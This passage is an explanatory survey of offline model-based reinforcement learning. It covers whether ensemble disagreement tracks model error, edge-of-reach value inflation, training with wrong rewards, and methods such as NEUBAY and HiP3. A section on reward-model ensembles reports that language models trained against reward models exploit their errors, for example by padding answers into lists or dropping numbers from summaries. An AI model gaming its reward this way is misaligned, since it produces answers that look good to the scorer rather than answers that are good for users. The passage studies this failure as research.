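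The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of a collision grew with the car's energy on impact. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward while the average cost over five training runs stayed within the budget. A second version started from a policy trained on 25,000 recorded transitions, about ten minutes of driving, and also improved without exceeding the budget. Even if all five training runs were independent and stayed within the budget, they would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a run exceeding it is below about 45%.

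## Do neural network ensembles meet the assumptions?

The theorems require an upper bound on the model's error, a set of models that contains the true model, or a calibrated band. Practical algorithms instead use the disagreement among a few neural networks, which works only if disagreement is large wherever the model is wrong.

Suppose a model's errors at three state-action pairs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the disagreement there is 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. The disagreement is in the same order as the errors but ten times too small, which a larger λ can fix. If the disagreement at the third pair were zero, no λ would help. A test must therefore check the size of the disagreement as well as the ranking.

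### Ranking the errors

When Lu and colleagues tested models on datasets from other policies, the rank correlation between penalty and error was about 0.8. For a second test, under model exploitation, they trained policies in the model without a penalty and picked the five whose model return most exceeded their real return. They ran these policies in the model, then loaded each imagined state and action into the simulator to see what would really have happened next.

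On half-cheetah, the rank correlation for the mixture's standard deviation fell from 0.82 to 0.61, and the correlations for MOPO's and MOReL's penalties both fell to 0.58. On the hopper, the correlation for the mixture's standard deviation stayed at 0.79. So on one of the two robots, the penalties became less informative where the agent was exploiting the model.

Lu and colleagues also found that large errors tend to come in spikes, and that an imagined run can return to realistic states afterward. They tested whether the penalties could pick out the largest 1% of errors. Average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are correct, was about 0.25, or about three false alarms for every real one. Guessing would score 0.01.

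The penalties were worse at detecting distance from the data than at detecting large errors. When two predictions were chosen at random, one with a large error and one with a smaller error, the one with the large error had the higher penalty 90% of the time. For one prediction far from the data and one closer to it, the farther one had the higher penalty 79% of the time. An ensemble can therefore be confident far from its data. This is useful if the model generalises there, but a fixed dataset gives no way to check whether it does.

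More recent tests on models that predict compressed features, instead of positions and speeds, are less encouraging. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a correlation between disagreement and error of 0.678 when a policy trained for the task chose the actions, but only 0.027 when the actions were random, which is no evidence of a relationship. Combining disagreement with a measure of closeness to the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone.

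*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes one way ensemble disagreement can fail to signal error. It studies the type of model used in Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from images, on four simulated control tasks. When an ordinary ensemble starts from an unfamiliar state, its predictions tend to become increasingly wild, and disagreement rises with the error. The Dreamer-type model's predictions instead drifted back towards familiar states. Disagreement then fell because the training data covered those states well, even though the real robot would have been in a different state.

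For example, after a cart rolls off the dock, a model might predict that it is back on the track. Every ensemble member can predict accurately what happens on the track, so their predictions agree from then on. If the familiar states also have high rewards, the model overestimates the return, and Berger and colleagues observed such overestimates. Their evidence for the drift toward familiar states comes partly from looking at plots of simulated runs, and they present the drift as an observation rather than a definitive finding.

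### The size of the disagreement

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) measured both properties on RWM-U, a published ensemble of five networks for a four-legged robot. RWM-U subtracts the members' disagreement from the reward, much as MOPO subtracts its penalty. Singh used the released model and 200 seconds of recorded walking.

Over 100 predicted steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. But only 4.6% of errors were within one standard deviation, as measured by the disagreement, compared with 68% for a calibrated Gaussian. Even one step ahead, only 16% were. To reach 68%, the disagreement would have to be 6.6 times as large at one step and 31 times as large over 100 steps.

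The one-step figure is the relevant one for MOPO's theorem, which bounds one-step errors and adds them up using the telescoping lemma. A larger λ could make up for a constant factor of 6.6, but this would raise the share of covered errors to only 68%, and the theorem requires every error to be covered. Some of the shortfall may also be noise in the recordings, which disagreement is not meant to measure.

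Part of the problem is that the five members are not really separate networks. They share one large network and differ only in small output layers, so 89% of each member's parameters are identical to the others'. Singh also trained fully separate networks. At one step, their mean squared error was 2.6 times what their disagreement implied, compared with 7.6 times for a shared network trained on the same data. Separate networks came closer but still underestimated their errors. (This comparison used only four independent stretches of data.)

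RWM-U's way of making long predictions widens the gap. At each step, the released code averages the five members' predictions and feeds the result back to all of them. The disagreement at step 100 therefore reflects one step of divergence, while the error has built up over 100 steps. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, as in the version of PETS where each particle keeps the same member throughout, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

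Singh also found a flaw in how the members learn their predicted variance. The code draws a sample from the predicted Gaussian and uses its squared distance from the observed outcome y as the loss. On average, this loss is

(μ − y)² + σ²,

which is lowest when σ = 0. The networks therefore learn to predict no randomness, whatever the environment is like. The usual Gaussian likelihood loss avoids this. RWM-U does not use the predicted variance in its penalty, so the flaw does little harm there. In MOPO, where the penalty is the predicted standard deviation, the same loss would push the penalty towards zero.

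The tuning results of Lu and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with a correctly sized penalty. In MOPO's theorem, λ depends only on the discount factor and the largest reward, so it should be the same for every hopper dataset. They found that the standard deviation of the mixture worked best with λ = 4.5 on random hopper data and λ = 37 on medium data. Tuning λ, the type of penalty, the number of models and the length of imagined runs for each dataset nearly doubled MOPO's average score, from 34.2 to 65.2.

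One remedy is conformal calibration, which rescales the disagreement until the band contains a chosen share of held-out errors. *UNIQ* (2026) applies this to an ensemble of critics because the scale of their disagreement varies between tasks. Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each prediction length on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. This restored coverage at one standard deviation. At two standard deviations and 100 steps, coverage was 84% instead of 95%, because very large errors were more common than under a Gaussian distribution. When models were tested on episodes outside their training data, rescaling met the target in only 72 of 180 checks.

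Even a successful rescaling would not give an admissible error estimator, because the conformal guarantee requires future cases to resemble the calibration cases, and policy search changes which cases arise. Singh trained no policies and tested only one robot walking on flat ground, so the effect of the undersized penalty on a finished policy is unknown.

### Single models that match an ensemble

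Ensembles still improve results on many benchmarks, but some of the benefit may not come from measuring uncertainty. If so, a single model with the right properties should perform as well.

*Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) replaces MOPO's ensemble with a single, more flexible model. The usual Gaussian networks predict each state variable independently, so they can predict impossible states when the variables depend on one another. For example, if a joint could be at either 0° or 90° and the state records the cosine and sine of its angle, the possible pairs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Drawing the two values independently can also give (0, 0) or (1, 1), which do not correspond to any angle.

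An autoregressive model predicts the variables one at a time, each conditional on those before it. If it draws a cosine of 1 for an angle, it then predicts a sine of 0. Benechehab and colleagues used the model's own predicted variance as the penalty and report better results on D4RL than with ensembles. They conclude that accurate one-step uncertainty estimates matter for the final policy. This penalty suits deterministic simulators, but in a noisy environment it would penalise inherent randomness, such as a fair coin flip, just as MOPO does.

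*Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) gives a different explanation of why ensembles help online agents. The experiments used the algorithm of Janner and colleagues on a simulated humanoid with four kinds of model: one network or seven, each with or without predicted noise. Seven networks with predicted noise gave the best policies, although their squared prediction error was similar to that of a single network without it. The agent's value function differed more, changing much less sharply between nearby states when the agent used the seven networks.

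By the telescoping lemma, a prediction error matters only through its effect on the next state's value, so it does less harm where value changes gradually. An ensemble with noise smooths the value function because the agent trains on many slightly different next states. At the edge of the dock, for instance, value drops by 20 all at once. Averaging over next states with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres turns this drop into a slope of at most 16 per metre.

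The paper then smooths the value function directly in two ways, using a single model without noise. One method limits how much each layer of the value network can stretch its input. The other searches for the small change of state that alters the value most, and penalises the resulting change in value. On five simulated robots, agents with one model and this smoothing outperformed agents with an ensemble and used less computing power.

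The theorem behind this result assumes deterministic dynamics, and its error bound grows with the square of the value function's slope. A smoother value function therefore tightens the bound, but it may fit the true values less well. At the dock, a slope of 16 per metre makes positions just past the edge look much better than they are. An offline agent can't discover this error by falling off, as an online agent could.

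### Failure with a perfect model

If penalties work by correcting for model error, a perfect model should need no penalty. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and leaving everything else unchanged. This made the uncertainty zero, so MOPO and similar methods applied no penalty. The agents failed completely on most environments.

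The cause was that the imagined runs were short and started from recorded states, so the agent could reach some states only on the last step. The agent uses the values of these states in its training targets but never takes an action from them, so nothing corrects those values. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states.

Suppose the cart's imagined runs start three or four metres from the dock and last two steps, and no push moves the cart more than a metre. The cart can reach the one-metre mark only at the end of a run. If the value network happens to assign that position a value of 50, the targets become

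- 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46 at two metres
- 1 + 0.9 × 46 = 42.4 at three metres
- 1 + 0.9 × 42.4 = 39.2 at four metres.

The true value at four metres is 3.44, and the model made no mistakes. In a neural network, raising the values at two and three metres can also raise the value at one metre, which raises the targets again. Meanwhile, the policy learns to head for the states with the most inflated values.

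Value estimates did explode in the D4RL experiments. Model error could explain this only if the model predicted rewards of around 100 million, but its predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the real ones. Sims and colleagues conclude that existing penalties help mainly because they happen to lower the value of edge-of-reach states, which are often far from the data.

MOPO's theorem is still correct, but it assumes that the agent finds the policy with the highest penalised return over full-length runs, and training on runs of a few steps doesn't do that. Good results with a penalty after such training are therefore weak evidence that the penalty measures model error. The penalty may also stop working as models improve and disagreement shrinks. RAVL, the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose, is pessimistic about values instead of dynamics, and it still works with the true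 simulator.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give another reason to be careful with benchmark scores. They trained offline agents on the D4RL hopper data after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards negated. The resulting policies often moved forward better than the policy that collected the data, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true rewards. They also stayed upright for longer. The paper reports similar results with several algorithms on dozens of datasets.

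MOReL's HALT state shows how this can happen. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the dataset records them all as zero. Any policy that leaves the data goes to HALT and receives −1 at every later step, while a policy that never leaves receives zero. The agent therefore learns to stay within the data for as long as possible. Recording negated rewards instead of zeros has much the same effect, because none of them is below −1.

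An agent can do well just by staying within its data if the data are biased in the right direction. Recordings of a hopping robot end when it falls, so the only way to stay within the data for a long time is to keep hopping. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that contains a key and lava. Runs that touched the lava ended early, while runs that reached the key could stay there. A pessimistic agent learned to reach the key under each of three wrong rewards, but an agent that imitated the data did not.

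A sufficiently pessimistic agent provably approximately solves a constrained decision process whose constraint is never to leave the data. The proof covers MOPO, MOReL, ARMOR and Uehara and Sun's method, among others. If every policy that stays within the data is nearly optimal, the learned policy is too, whatever the recorded rewards. The agent is also safe if the data contain only safe states. The theorem assumes that the data cover everything the optimal policy does.

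This kind of pessimism is useful, but it makes high scores harder to interpret, since they may come from how the data was collected. Li and colleagues recommend also training each algorithm on wrong rewards to measure how much of its performance comes from maximising the correct ones. They warn that the bias can also conflict with the designer's goals, in which case even correct rewards won't produce the intended behaviour.

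### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train on human feedback. They first train a reward model, a network that scores answers, on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, and it can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

If a whole answer counts as one action, the decision problem has a single step. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action and the score is the return. There are no later states, so errors cannot build up over a run, and the factors of 1/(1 − γ) that weaken the other bounds disappear. The remaining question is whether the ensemble's disagreement is large where the scores are too high.

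Here are three reward models' scores for three answers to the same prompt.

| | Plain answer | Odd answer | Padded list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Model B | 3.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Model C | 2.9 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Average | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Lowest score | 2.9 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Average minus half the variance | 3.0 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| True quality | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The average ranks the odd answer above the plain one, and both cautious scores correctly reverse that order. But every method ranks the padded list highest, because all three models score it too high by about the same amount.

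Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested both cautious scores in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and combined five of these into an ensemble. When they picked the best of many sampled answers by a single model's score, the gold score eventually fell as the number of samples grew. Taking the lowest score or subtracting the variance almost eliminated this decline and improved the gold score by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented it. The results held when a quarter of the training preferences were wrong.

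This set-up cannot reveal errors that the gold model shares with the ensemble, because the gold model defines what counts as a good answer. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) looked for shared errors by comparing ensembles of reward models that differed only in the random seed of their final training with ensembles whose members also differed in their pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses general text. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining generalised better, and both kinds did better than a single reward model.

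But neither kind of ensemble prevented exploitation entirely. Language models trained for helpfulness learned to write more of their answers as lists, and those trained to write factually consistent summaries learned to leave out numbers. Taking the lowest score didn't help because all the reward models had similar faults. As with Singh's shared network, members with a common origin tend to make the same mistakes. Separate pretraining removes some of these shared mistakes, but members trained on the same human preferences can still learn the same misleading patterns.

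### Averaging over the ensemble

If disagreement measures error so imperfectly, an agent could use the ensemble without penalizing disagreement. Ni and colleagues do this in NEUBAY, which takes the approach they tested on a two-armed bandit, an agent that has memory, and applies it to simulated robots. As in the bandit, the agent trains across all the ensemble members and adapts during deployment.

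Removing the penalty also removes a defence against inflated values, and NEUBAY replaces that defence with very long imagined runs. The value estimate at the end of an H-step run has a weight of γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, this weight is 0.95 after five steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. Over a long run, almost all of the estimated return comes from predicted rewards, so an error in the final value estimate has little effect.

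Long runs are possible only if model errors stay small. NEUBAY still uses disagreement as a stopping rule, ending a run when it exceeds the largest value found in the dataset. It also rescales the features inside each network to limit how much a single step can change the predicted state. On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the imagined runs lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. When Ni and colleagues lowered the cut-off to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, runs became much shorter and the average score on the twelve D4RL robot datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

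The method also needs a large ensemble. On the same datasets, 100 members scored 80.1, 20 scored 71.6 and five scored 65.9.

NEUBAY had the highest average score on seven of 33 datasets, but only three of those improvements were statistically significant. The best conservative methods that use a dynamics model had higher averages on all four groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
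|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Ant mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies and 5 of 7 datasets of medium quality with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 datasets of medium quality with narrow coverage. Adding a penalty to NEUBAY raised its score on the hopper's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8. But in the mazes, even the smallest penalty that Ni and colleagues tried lowered its average score from 43.2 to 5.0 on the four datasets where NEUBAY scored at all.

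It is also unclear how much of NEUBAY's success comes from adapting during deployment. A version without memory, which cannot adapt this way, scored 75.8 on the D4RL robots and 66.8 on the NeoRL robots, where it did slightly better than the full method. Memory was essential only in the mazes, where the average score fell to 1.3 without it. On the standard robots, long imagined runs seem to matter more than adaptation.

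Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by running policies in the real environment, a common practice in the field. They suggest bringing back the penalty where safety is critical.

### Choosing the degree of pessimism later

An agent that will get some real experience after offline training doesn't have to commit to a level of pessimism in advance. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares offline policies as starting points for further learning. The most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, but the most optimistic one did best when the dynamics and rewards changed, possibly because it was more likely to explore beyond the old data. The same reversal appeared in four controlled settings.

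The paper's method, HiP3, therefore trains a pool of policies offline, with different balances between predicted reward and certainty. Varying λ in the usual penalised reward may miss some of these balances. Suppose one policy scores 10 for reward and 0 for certainty, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. For any two weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme policies gets a weighted total of at least 5, while the third gets 4. The agent therefore never chooses the third policy, even though it may be the best place to start. HiP3 instead searches for policies near each of several target ratios of reward to certainty.

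During real interaction, a selector picks a policy from the pool at each step based on the current state, and the agent continues to train the chosen policy. On D4RL tasks, HiP3 had the best average performance of the methods compared whether or not the task changed, with a clearer lead when it did.

The accompanying theorem concerns the offline search and shows that the main stage of training approaches a point where no small change to the policy improves all its objectives at once. These objectives come from the learned model, so the theorem gives no lower bound on real return. The selector learns from real rewards and has no cost budget, so an optimistic policy can cause an accident before the selector learns to avoid that policy.
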